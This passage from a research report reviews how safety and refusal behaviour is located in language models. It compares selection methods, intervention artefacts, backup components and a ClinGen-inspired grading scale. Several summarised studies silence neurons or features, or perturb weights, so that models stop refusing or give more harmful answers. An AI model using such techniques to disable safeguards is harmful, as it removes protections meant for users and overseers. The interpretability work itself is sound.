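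Mean replacement hardly changes a neuron that is equally active on all prompts. Many weight-only neurons are of this kind, so they would look irrelevant to refusal even if the model could not refuse without them. Zeroing can make such a neuron look important to refusal because removing it impairs the model on every kind of text. A fair comparison of the two lists therefore reports the results of both interventions and the effect of each on ordinary tasks.

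Li, Zhang and colleagues used mean replacement because the rest of the model may never normally receive a value of zero. They checked that replacing a neuron changed the length of the activation vector by less than 0.5% on average. This is only mildly reassuring, because one neuron among thousands seldom changes the length by much, whatever its effect on later layers.

Realistic values can still combine into an unrealistic state, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Patching the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each neuron naturally produces the value 1. If researchers patch enough pairs of states, the same happens with any shape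 except a box aligned with the neurons' axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three common techniques in working models, including patching with a mean difference, and all three produced states outside the usual range.

Some of these unnatural states do no harm. If the next layer's weights ignore the change, the output is exactly what it would have been. The danger is that the new state activates a route the model never otherwise uses. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its neurons adds its first two inputs, subtracts the last two, and outputs 0 if the total is negative:

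| Input | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| **Class A:** 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class A:** 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class B:** 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Class B:** 0, 0, 1, 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **Altered class B:** 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron is inactive on every natural input, and two other neurons distinguish the classes. The last row shows the result of adding the average difference between the classes to the first class B input. The network then outputs A, but only because this addition activates the normally inactive neuron. The two neurons that usually distinguish the classes are inactive, so the changed output does not confirm that the direction carries the distinction. An intervention could change a language model's refusals in a similar way, through components that natural inputs do not activate.

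Matched controls help rule out general disturbance as the cause of an effect, since changing random neurons also disturbs the model. They are less useful when only one particular change activates a hidden pathway. An intervention can also appear harmless on the prompts tested but change behaviour on others. Grant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how far their altered states depart from natural ones and to repeat the test in varied contexts. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

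### Candidates that recur but fail

A component can turn up in every search and still have very little effect. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that start a translation in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. They ran the search four times, with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese, and in each model 22 features appeared in all four searches. They then set each feature to zero, or doubled it, and scored 862 translations for quality.

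Only one feature in each model had robust effects in both directions. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised quality by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four original settings, and zeroing it lowered quality by 0.5 to 5.9. Doubling it also improved translation in all 23 language settings tested, including some that didn't involve English. The other 21 features are an unusually good control group because they had passed the same selection.

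The test had to both silence and amplify features, because silencing alone would have ranked a different feature first, ahead of the one that Nguyen and colleagues singled out. In Gemma 3, zeroing that other feature lowered English-to-Chinese translation quality by 19.7 points, against 3.3 for theirs. Doubling it also lowered quality, so translation probably depends on a particular amount of it rather than being started by it.

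The count of one in 22 depends on how large an effect must be to count. Six more of the Gemma 3 features improved quality in all four settings when doubled and reduced it in all four when zeroed, but their effects were smaller. Nguyen and colleagues tested features one at a time. Some of the features that failed could be compensating for each other, which only joint tests would reveal.

### Different rows, similar refusals

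In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar and colleagues compared seven methods for selecting rows of weights, testing each by zeroing the rows it selected. The four simplest were random choice, average weight magnitude, Wanda scores summed across each row, and MeanActivation, which is the average size of a row's output. Two others estimate how much each row contributes to the model's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backwards from the output, and integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The seventh, Consensus-2, averages the LRP and IG rankings.

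The first test measured general language ability in five base models using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If a selector correctly identifies the rows that matter least, zeroing them should raise perplexity only a little. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose normal perplexity is 10.6. Stability is the rank correlation between scores from 8 passages of text and scores from 128.

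| Selector | Stability | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Magnitude** | uses no text | 1,050,000 |
| **Random** | uses no text | 762,000 |
| **Wanda, by row** | 0.9998 | 360,000 |
| **MeanActivation** | 0.994 | 140,000 |
| **LRP** | 0.913 | 830 |
| **IG** | 0.965 | 98 |
| **Consensus-2** | 0.945 | 66 |

The most stable rankings were among the least valid. Guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so Wanda and MeanActivation had marked rows as dispensable when the model could not work without them. Even Consensus-2 badly damaged the model, reducing average accuracy on eight tasks from 67% to 39%.

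Agreement between a weight score and an activity score also didn't guarantee that either was reliable. The magnitude and MeanActivation rankings had a correlation of 0.71 across all the rows of this model, yet both failed the test. They also ranked rows in roughly the opposite order from LRP and IG.

The order of the selectors varied between models. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the lowest 10% by Wanda or MeanActivation left perplexity unchanged at 19, while LRP, IG and Consensus-2 raised it to between 36 and 57. Wanda was designed for single weights, so its poor results apply only to its use on whole rows.

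#### Making models refuse more

In the second test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse more. They estimated how far each row pushed the next word towards a compliant opening on harmful prompts, compared with matched harmless ones, and penalised rows that ordinary text depends on. They ran LRP, IG and random selection on four instruction-tuned models, and Consensus-2 and MeanActivation on one, with five kinds of request.

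The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rates on harmful requests and, in brackets, the share of rows zeroed. The controls zeroed randomly chosen rows, with the same number in each layer as in the LRP selection.

| Kind of request | LRP | IG | Layer-matched controls | Jaccard overlap of LRP and IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate** | 82% (2%) | 84% (0.5%) | 27% | 0.059 |
| **Crime** | 91% (2%) | 84% (0.5%) | 26% | 0.057 |
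| **Adult** | 49% (1%) | 54% (0.5%) | 4% | 0.046 |
| **Medical** | 74% (10%) | 58% (1%) | 0.3% | 0.047 |
| **Legal** | 48% (10%) | 54% (1%) | 0.5% | 0.041 |

The unaltered model refused 49% of the hate requests and 2% of the legal ones. MeanActivation cut refusals of hate requests to 12%.

The controls are good evidence that the particular rows matter, not just their layers. In all five cases, LRP's rows produced at least 45 points more refusal than the average of three random sets. However, the margin is partly due to the random rows lowering refusal. On hate requests they lowered it from 49% to 27%, so LRP's gain is 54 points over the controls but only 33 over the unaltered model.

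Across the four models, the LRP and IG lists had a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6%, so 6% to 11% of each list was also on the other. The 11% is close to the 12 shared neurons out of 100 in the invented example. LRP and a random list had a Jaccard overlap of 0.5%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can produce it.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the overlap and the refusal rates describe different sets. The overlap compares equally long lists, the top 1% from each method. The refusal tests usually compared sets of unequal size. The two sets were the same size in only 2 of 20 comparisons across the four models, and for hate requests LRP's set was four times the size of IG's. The tests also never zeroed only the shared rows or only the unshared ones, so the shared rows may account for much of the change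 in refusals.

The zeroing that increased refusals of hate and crime requests also lowered accuracy on maths problems by 22 to 34 points, from 51%. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions rose from about 30% to between 66% and 88%. Where LRP-guided zeroing had to cover 10% of the rows, maths accuracy fell to zero. Zeroing these rows is therefore enough to produce refusals, but the effect is only partly specific to harmful requests. Eswar and colleagues do not claim that the model needs these rows to comply.

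In Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the rows in LRP's top 1% lay in two of the three MLP matrices. Eswar and colleagues describe this as a concentration, but those two matrices hold two-thirds of the model's rows, so the figure is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems.

#### Intersection and veto

Eswar and colleagues also compared the intersection, which is the set of rows in the lowest 30% by both LRP and IG, with veto sets, which each contain rows in the lowest 30% by only one method. They tested only perplexity in this comparison, not refusal.

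| Rows zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| **Consensus-2, lowest 30%** | 66 | 187 |
| **Intersection** | 10.7 | 21 |
| **Veto set, low on LRP only** | 28 | 63 |
| **Veto set, low on IG only** | 28 | 42 |

They also zeroed the corresponding high-ranked rows, where more damage indicates a better selection. The LRP veto set again did better than Consensus-2, and they conclude that rows on which the methods disagree carry the stronger causal signal. But the sets probably differ greatly in size. Of the rows that Consensus-2 selected in Llama, 66% were in the lowest 30% by both methods. This implies that about 20% of all rows are in the lowest 30% by both methods, and that each veto set contains about 10%. Zeroing just 10% of the rows using Consensus-2 gave a perplexity of 16, which is better than the result for either veto set.

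The intersection's result is also hard to explain. If the intersection really contains 20% of the rows, it should include almost all of Consensus-2's lowest 10%, yet zeroing it did less damage than zeroing that 10% alone. The results for high-ranked rows don't help, because the perplexities are 1.5 million and 3.3 million, and a model is useless at either. Until someone repeats the comparison with sets of equal size, it is weak evidence on whether agreed or disputed components matter more.

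#### Comparing selectors at equal size

*Faithfulness to Refusal* does not directly test static weight analysis against activation contrast. Apart from random choice, Magnitude is its only score that uses no data, and the refusal test did not include it. MeanActivation measures overall activity, not the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. LRP and IG disagree, but they are the same kind of method, since both trace effects through a running model to the same output.

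Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, compared equal-sized sets of weights chosen by selectors from different families. They added random noise to each selector's top-ranked weights and measured how often the model then gave harmful answers. On HarmBench, Llama-3-8B's rate was 15.3% before any change and 15.6% after adding noise to a random 1% of the weights. Adding noise to the top 1% raised the rate to 28.5% when the weights were ranked by removal effect (the activation-based score of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues), 36.8% with Wanda and 37.6% with SNIP.

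The highest rate, 59.1%, came from the researchers' own score, which multiplies how quickly a judge model's safety rating changes with a weight by an estimate of how much that weight typically varies. This score may benefit from measuring safety directly, whereas SNIP relies on the probability of a fixed answer.

Both kinds of selector found weights that mattered far more than random ones. But this isn't a direct test of weight analysis against activation contrast, because Wanda and SNIP depend on data and the removal effect is not a pure contrast. Qi and colleagues chose their random weights from the whole model without matching layers or magnitudes, so some of the advantage over chance could come from selecting sensitive layers. A low-scoring list could also contain real safety weights that compensate for one another, though adding noise to the whole list at once makes that less likely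 than testing weights one at a time.

### Backup components

Two different arrangements could produce the 23-point interaction in the invented example. In the first, suppose the model refuses a request when some internal score exceeds 10. The score is normally 14, and each disputed group contributes 3. Removing either group leaves 11, so the model still refuses, but removing both leaves 8, so it doesn't. The model can lose one group and still refuse without any other neuron changing its behaviour, because the normal score is 4 above the threshold.

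In the other arrangement, one group of components is nearly inactive until the other fails. This is compensation in the strict sense, as in some gene knockouts. A researcher can tell the two arrangements apart by silencing one group and recording the other. If the recorded group's activity rises, it is compensating.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, made recordings of this kind in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for sparse-autoencoder features whose joint removal ended the refusal. They succeeded on 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of random active features almost never worked. Of the features they identified, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they seemed necessary.

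When Prakash and colleagues removed both active and silent features, refusal ended on about 600 prompts in Llama and about 280 in Gemma. When they removed only the active ones, it ended on 372 and 103, even though removing a silent feature should change nothing. They infer that silent features switch on when the active ones are removed, and in Llama they observed this directly for 74% of the silent features they examined.

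About 97% of those features switched on at the marker that opens the text. In these models, a token's activity depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the features were responding to the intervention itself rather than to the user's request. They may still help maintain refusal, because later tokens can draw on the opening marker, but they could also be a sign of the unnatural states that Grant and colleagues describe. In Gemma, the reactivated features appeared at a wider range of tokens, which fits compensation better.

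The study also shows how two groups of features can look interchangeable without being backups for each other. Prakash and colleagues used a statistical model of interactions to find additional features. In Llama, removing only these ended the refusal in 89% of the cases they tested, but it also switched off 12% of the original active features and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%. The two groups therefore seem to lie largely on one pathway, so removing both should reduce refusal by less than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone.

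#### Searching again after each removal

To find backups that are silent in the intact model, Li, Zhang and colleagues repeated their whole search on a progressively altered one. In each round they patched candidate neurons and measured how far the probability of a refusal's first word fell, averaged over 250 harmful prompts. They scored each candidate against the 300 control neurons:

Z = (candidate's average fall − controls' average fall) / standard deviation among controls.

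If the controls average a fall of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a candidate with a fall of 0.01 has a Z of 4.5. The researchers then converted Z to a p-value and limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The conversion assumes that the effects of control neurons follow a bell curve, and 300 controls are too few to check directly how often chance produces a one-in-a-thousand effect.

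After each round, they fixed the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and started again, with new recordings, candidates and controls. These are the numbers of neurons they confirmed for text prompts in four of the ten models:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | 76 | 22 | 7 |
| **GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking** | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 64 | 29 | 30 |
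| **Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking** | 50 | 55 | 25 |

The search was finding fewer new neurons in Qwen2.5-VL, but in Gemma the third round found as many as the second. Some of the neurons found later may not be backups. Because the patching budget was fixed, removing the confirmed neurons from the ranking moved others high enough to be tested. Testing further down the original ranking without silencing any neurons would show how many of the new ones had been missed only because they ranked too low.

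Silencing all the confirmed neurons together cut refusals by 9 to 33 points on prompts like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection. Accuracy on a broad set of exam questions changed by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models with results, so the neurons are fairly specific to refusal, but in most of the models they account for only part of it. Because the method measured only the first word, it may have missed components whose influence builds up over several words. Kompella and Mahajan found such an influence in Sarvam-30B.

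The same search could continue in the invented model, which still refuses 64% of harmful requests with both disputed groups silenced. The 12 agreed neurons probably account for much of that, and silencing them too would show roughly how much. Any remaining refusals must come from the 9,812 neurons on neither list. Every matched control stayed within a point of the baseline, but random samples would rarely include a few backups scattered among so many neurons. To find them, the researcher would have to recalculate both scores on the altered model and see which neurons had risen in the rankings.

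## Deciding whether the evidence converges

After scoring a model's components, comparing the lists and silencing the disputed groups, a researcher must decide what the results show together. Clinical geneticists face a similar decision when they choose which genes to include in a diagnostic test. They follow written rules, which they have used to overturn many published claims.

### ClinGen's rules for genes and diseases

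The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, grades claims that a single gene causes a disease. *Evaluating the Clinical Validity of Gene-Disease Associations* (Strande, Riggs and colleagues, 2017) set out the original rules. Curators read the published studies and award up to 12 points for genetic evidence, such as a variant that occurs in the affected members of a family but not in healthy ones. They award up to 6 for experimental evidence, such as mice that develop the disease after losing the gene. The total determines the claim's class. The table follows ClinGen's *Gene Clinical Validity Curation Process Standard Operating Procedure* (2022).

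| Class | Points | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited** | 0.1–6 | At least one plausible human variant |
| **Moderate** | 7–11 | None |
| **Strong** | 12–18 | Usually not yet repeated over time |
| **Definitive** | 12–18 | At least two independent publications over at least three years |

Within the main cap on experimental evidence, there are also caps of 2 points for studies of the gene's normal function, 2 for studies of altered cells, and 4 for animal or cell models of the disease. These add up to 8 points, but only 6 count. If the gene also has 5 genetic points, its total is 11, which puts it in the moderate class. Strande and colleagues explain that the caps stop a large amount of weak evidence from adding up to a high class.

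Without human genetic evidence, even a full experimental score is not enough to establish a relationship between a gene and a disease. In *Evidence-Based Assessment of Genes in Dilated Cardiomyopathy*, Jordan, Peterson and colleagues (2021) graded 51 genes that researchers had linked to this disease, in which the heart enlarges and pumps weakly. Only 19 had moderate or stronger evidence. One gene, *LRRC10*, earned all 6 experimental points, partly from animal studies, but the panel rejected the published human evidence and so classified the gene as having no known relationship with the disease.

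ClinGen lets curators count each piece of evidence only once, and it assigns no points to contradictory evidence. Curators describe the contradictory evidence, and a panel of experts decides whether it outweighs the supporting evidence. The panel marks a claim as disputed if the original evidence no longer looks convincing or new evidence conflicts with it, and as refuted if the contradictory evidence clearly outweighs the support.

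A limited class, by contrast, may only mean that few people have studied the link. In *Systematic gene-disease relationship (GDR) curation unveils 61 gene-disease associations*, Zonic, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) graded the evidence for 109 gene–disease pairs both with and without records from their own diagnostic company. The extra records raised the class of 21 genes. The score linking *NOTCH3* to one brain disease rose from 4.6 points to 14, which moved it from limited to strong.

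### The Brugada reappraisal

Brugada syndrome is an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. *Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death* (Hosseini, Kim and colleagues, 2018) examined 21 genes that laboratories routinely tested in patients. Three teams, working separately, all graded the evidence as definitive for *SCN5A* and limited for the other 20. Nine experts then reviewed the results and voted unanimously to reclassify those 20 as disputed.

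The review included a gene only if it had both genetic and experimental evidence, so two kinds of evidence had supported each of the 20 that failed. Researchers had picked 19 of them because they seemed biologically plausible, then looked for rare variants in patients. Finding such variants is weak evidence, because healthy people carry rare variants in most genes. Larger databases later showed that some of the variants were too common to cause the disease. One variant in *KCNJ8* occurs in 1 in 250 people, eight times as many as have the syndrome.

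The experiments had a similar weakness. The *KCNJ8* variant doubled an electrical current in cultured cells, which suggested a mechanism, but nobody had checked whether such tests could distinguish harmful variants from harmless ones. The evidence for *SCN5A* included a study with a proper comparison, in which 20.4% of patients carried a rare variant in the gene, compared with 2.4% of healthy controls. The same study covered 18 of the 20 disputed genes and found no significant excess of rare variants among patients in any of them.

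More recent reviews have not confirmed the role of the genes they covered. GenCC, a shared database of such gradings, shows that ClinGen reviewed *SCN10A* in July 2025 and left it disputed, though it allowed that variants in the gene may modify a person's risk. GenCC also lists *KCNE3* as disputed after an evaluation that month. According to the Monarch Initiative's *Brugada syndrome*, an entry in a disease database, ClinGen refuted *SCN3B* in December 2025, although mice without the gene are prone to abnormal heart rhythms. Those mice lack both copies, whereas the patients each had one altered copy, and the altered copies are at least as common in the population as the disease.

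### What carries over to a language model

For most of the Brugada genes, nobody had established how often an irrelevant gene would pass the same tests. Researchers can easily omit the same check when they study a language model. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that almost all neurons respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, so a difference alone, like a rare variant alone, means little. A difference is evidence only if matched controls seldom show one as large.

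ClinGen's rule of counting each result once applies directly here, as does its practice of describing contrary results instead of subtracting them from the supporting evidence. Its review schedule applies less well. ClinGen re-examines moderate claims after two years and limited or disputed ones after three, but a claim about a network needs review whenever someone retrains the model, since 100 fine-tuning examples can change which weights refusal is most sensitive to.

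ClinGen's low cap on experimental evidence should not carry over to language models. ClinGen says its caps are meant to limit weak evidence, but giving experiments half the weight of genetics also makes sense because cells and mice are only substitutes for patients. The *SCN3B* mice show how misleading such substitutes can be. An intervention on a network needs no substitute, because it changes the model being studied and measures the behaviour of interest. It should therefore count for more than either score, and no amount of agreement between the scores should replace it.

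A successful intervention is strong evidence for a location only if it would probably have failed at the wrong one. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at a chosen location in a language model. They found that the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

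An optimised edit presumably has enough freedom to produce the behaviour from many locations. Zeroing a neuron involves no optimisation, so it is less likely to produce a large and specific effect by accident. In either case, the controls should allow as much optimisation as the test. For example, researchers who optimise an edit at their favoured location should also optimise edits at random locations and compare the results.

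### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence from several methods. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each result.

A likelihood ratio measures how many times as often real safety components produce a result as other components do. Suppose an activation method lists 53.3% of a model's safety neurons and 6.7% of its other neurons. The ratio is then 53.3/6.7, or about 8, for a listed neuron and 46.7/93.3, or about 0.5, for an unlisted one.

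Consider a neuron in an invented model where 1% of neurons are safety components, which makes the prior odds 1 to 99. The neuron is on a weight list, with a ratio of 5, and on the activation list, with a ratio of 8. It also passes an intervention test that safety neurons pass 30 times as often as others. If the results are independent,

final odds = 1/99 × 5 × 8 × 30 = 12.1,

which is a probability of 12.1/13.1, or 92%. Agreement between the two lists would have taken it only to 29%.

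The two methods are independent if, among irrelevant neurons, being on one list doesn't make a neuron more likely to be on the other, and the same is true among real safety neurons. Methods that use the same prompts often fail this condition. If many of the harmful prompts mention weapons, an irrelevant neuron that responds to weapons can score highly on both methods. If 26.7% of the irrelevant neurons on the weight list are also on the activation list, instead of 6.7%, the activation ratio falls to 53.3/26.7, or 2, and the final probability falls to 75%.

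| Neuron | Weight ratio | Activation ratio | Intervention ratio | Probability before intervention | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On both lists, separate data** | 5 | 8 | 30 | 29% | 92% |
| **On both lists, shared data** | 5 | 2 | 30 | 9% | 75% |
| **Weight-only** | 5 | 0.5 | 30 | 2% | 43% |

Passing the intervention test multiplies each neuron's odds of being relevant by 30, but the neuron flagged only by weight analysis is still more likely to be irrelevant than not. If it also passed a further intervention test with different weaknesses and a likelihood ratio of 10, its probability of being relevant would rise to 88%.

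A Wanda list already includes some information about activity, so it is not fully independent of an activation list even if the two use different prompts. Wei and colleagues' weight list also depends partly on how the pruned models behaved, so multiplying full ratios for the list and the pruning results would count some evidence twice.

The ratios in the table are invented because nobody can yet measure the real ones. The share of matched controls that pass a test gives a rough estimate of how often irrelevant components pass. To estimate how often real safety components pass, researchers need components whose role they already know, perhaps in a model where they have planted a behaviour. The prior is also uncertain, and it strongly affects the result. If only 0.1% of neurons were safety components, the neuron with a 92% probability of being one would have a 55% probability instead.

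### A proposed scale

The field has no established scale for grading claims about safety components. The scale below is this report's proposal, and nobody has tested it.

| Grade | Entry conditions | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| **Nominated** | One scoring method lists the component, and usually lists it again when its data or settings change | Checksum of the model, scoring formula, prompts, list length and self-agreement |
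| **Concordant** | A weight method and an activation method both list it without sharing data, and their lists overlap more than matched random lists do | The same details for both methods, and the overlap beside the overlap expected by chance |
| **Causally supported** | Altering it changes refusal more than altering matched controls does, and affects other abilities less | Technique, replacement values, test prompts, how the researchers judged refusals, results for controls and other abilities, and every failed test |
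| **Established** | A second team confirms the effect with a different technique and new prompts, and no contrary result remains unanswered | Both teams' results, the effect of joint silencing, the search for backups and any rival sets |
| **Disputed** | A sound test contradicts the claim, or matched controls have as much effect | The contrary result, its sample size and an experiment that could settle the matter |

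Scores alone cannot raise a component above concordant on this scale, which reverses ClinGen's rule that experiments alone cannot support even a limited claim. A component can be causally supported without being concordant, because some real safety components appear on only one list. The report should still include which methods listed the component and which did not, because the neurons with 92% and 43% would both be causally supported and a reader would want to know how they differ.

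"Disputed" has ClinGen's meaning here. A weight-only or activation-only component starts as nominated, and becomes disputed only if someone finds evidence against it.

A grade applies only to what the researchers altered. If they silence 100 neurons together, the group can be causally supported while each neuron in it is only nominated. The grade is also limited to the model version and kinds of text tested. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found with chat-formatted text but that did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

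### Grading two published claims

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues claim that a small set of neurons is responsible for much of the refusal behaviour of Llama2-7B-Chat. Silencing those neurons made the model comply with most harmful requests, while silencing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Random neurons drawn from the same layers would have been a stronger control. But if the listed neurons mattered only because they lay in sensitive layers, silencing them should also have damaged general ability, which fell only slightly. The results therefore support the claim that the set as a whole has a causal role in refusal.

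The individual neurons are at most candidates for carrying the safety behaviour. Li, Su and colleagues ran the same method on a Llama-2-7B model with ten datasets, producing ten lists of neurons. After they removed neurons that also matter for everyday instructions, few of the rest were on all ten lists, so whether a neuron seems specific to safety often depends on the dataset.

An established grade requires a second team, and Qi, Wu and colleagues come close to providing one. They added noise to the weights that the same score ranked highest, and harmful answers rose much more than when they added noise to randomly chosen weights. However, they used Llama-3-8B, so their result supports the scoring method but not the particular neurons that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in another model.

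The other claim comes from SafeLayer, which locates safety in a run of consecutive layers with exact boundaries. Li, Su and colleagues could not find a consistent upper boundary. The exact boundaries are therefore disputed but not refuted, because the original code for counting refusals was unavailable and differences in the replacement code could explain part of the mismatch.

A weaker version of the SafeLayer claim still holds. Li, Su and colleagues reproduced the rough zone where activations on harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge. That evidence comes from activation contrast alone, so the zone is only a candidate for carrying the safety behaviour. Similarly, the evidence does not support the gene *SCN10A* as a sole cause of Brugada syndrome but leaves open a smaller role.

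### More than one location

The scale could be misleading if refusal has no single location. Lee, Liu and colleagues describe a general problem of underdetermination, in which several features appear to influence the same behaviour and researchers have no principled way to identify the true cause. Eswar and colleagues' results are an example. Their two selection methods each found rows whose removal made models refuse more, but the two lists had little overlap.

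Both results can be true, and both sets causally supported, if each claim is only that a set of rows can produce the effect. A claim that one set is the only location would become disputed once the other was found. An established grade therefore identifies one working part of a system that may have others, which is less than many readers will take "localization" to mean. If most random sets worked equally well, the controls would match the chosen set and no location would pass.

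Lee, Liu and colleagues also argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The proposed scale has no condition for prediction. A team could add one by predicting, before it silences a set, which kinds of request the model will stop refusing and which it will still refuse.

### Arbitrary cutoffs

The boundaries between grades are partly a matter of choice, as they are in ClinGen's system. Its working group set the points by consensus and adjusted them until gene–disease pairs with well-known answers fell into the expected classes. When Strande and colleagues tested the system, two genes scored 6.5, between limited and moderate, and experts on those diseases had to decide which class applied.

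Repeated testing can also add points without producing strong evidence. Jordan and colleagues found that *MYBPC3* and *LDB3* had enough points for a moderate class, but the panel lowered both to limited because laboratories had sequenced these genes many times over more than ten years and had found only modest, circumstantial evidence. Researchers also test components of a popular open model repeatedly, which gives each component many chances to pass, so those using the scale are asked to report every failure.

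Arbitrary cutoffs can still give consistent results. In the ClinGen trial, two curators working separately chose the same class for 29 of the 31 pairs with published evidence. The proposed scale has not been tested this way, and there are no safety components with agreed classifications for calibrating it. Two groups could at least grade the same published claims independently. If they often disagreed, conditions such as "a sound test" would need tighter definitions.

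### Where to edit

A component can be part of a mechanism and still be a poor place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, gave an early demonstration in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Researchers at the time used a method called causal tracing to decide which layers to edit when they wanted to replace a stored fact. The method adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

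tracing effect = (restored probability − noised probability) / (original probability − noised probability).

In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with the noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts the model knew and edited the MLP weights of one layer at a time to replace each fact with a false one. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the standard choice, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

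Average editing success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the high success rate shows that an edit can override a fact in layers where tracing finds little sign of it. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, the tracing effect did help to predict success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

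Later work has strengthened the case. Wang and Veitch succeeded at random locations while searching for the best edit at each one, so a single editing method cannot explain their result. Training the components that Chen, Chen and colleagues had located for arithmetic was not substantially better than training random ones, unless the components had been located in a model that was already fine-tuned.

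Location seems to matter more for removing a behaviour than for adding one, because an added behaviour can take effect from many places, while a deletion has to hit something the model is using. Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers by deleting a tiny set of weights, while deleting matched random weights had no effect. A team that wants to freeze, retrain or delete part of a model therefore has to compare the candidate sites on that task, even if one of them is already established.
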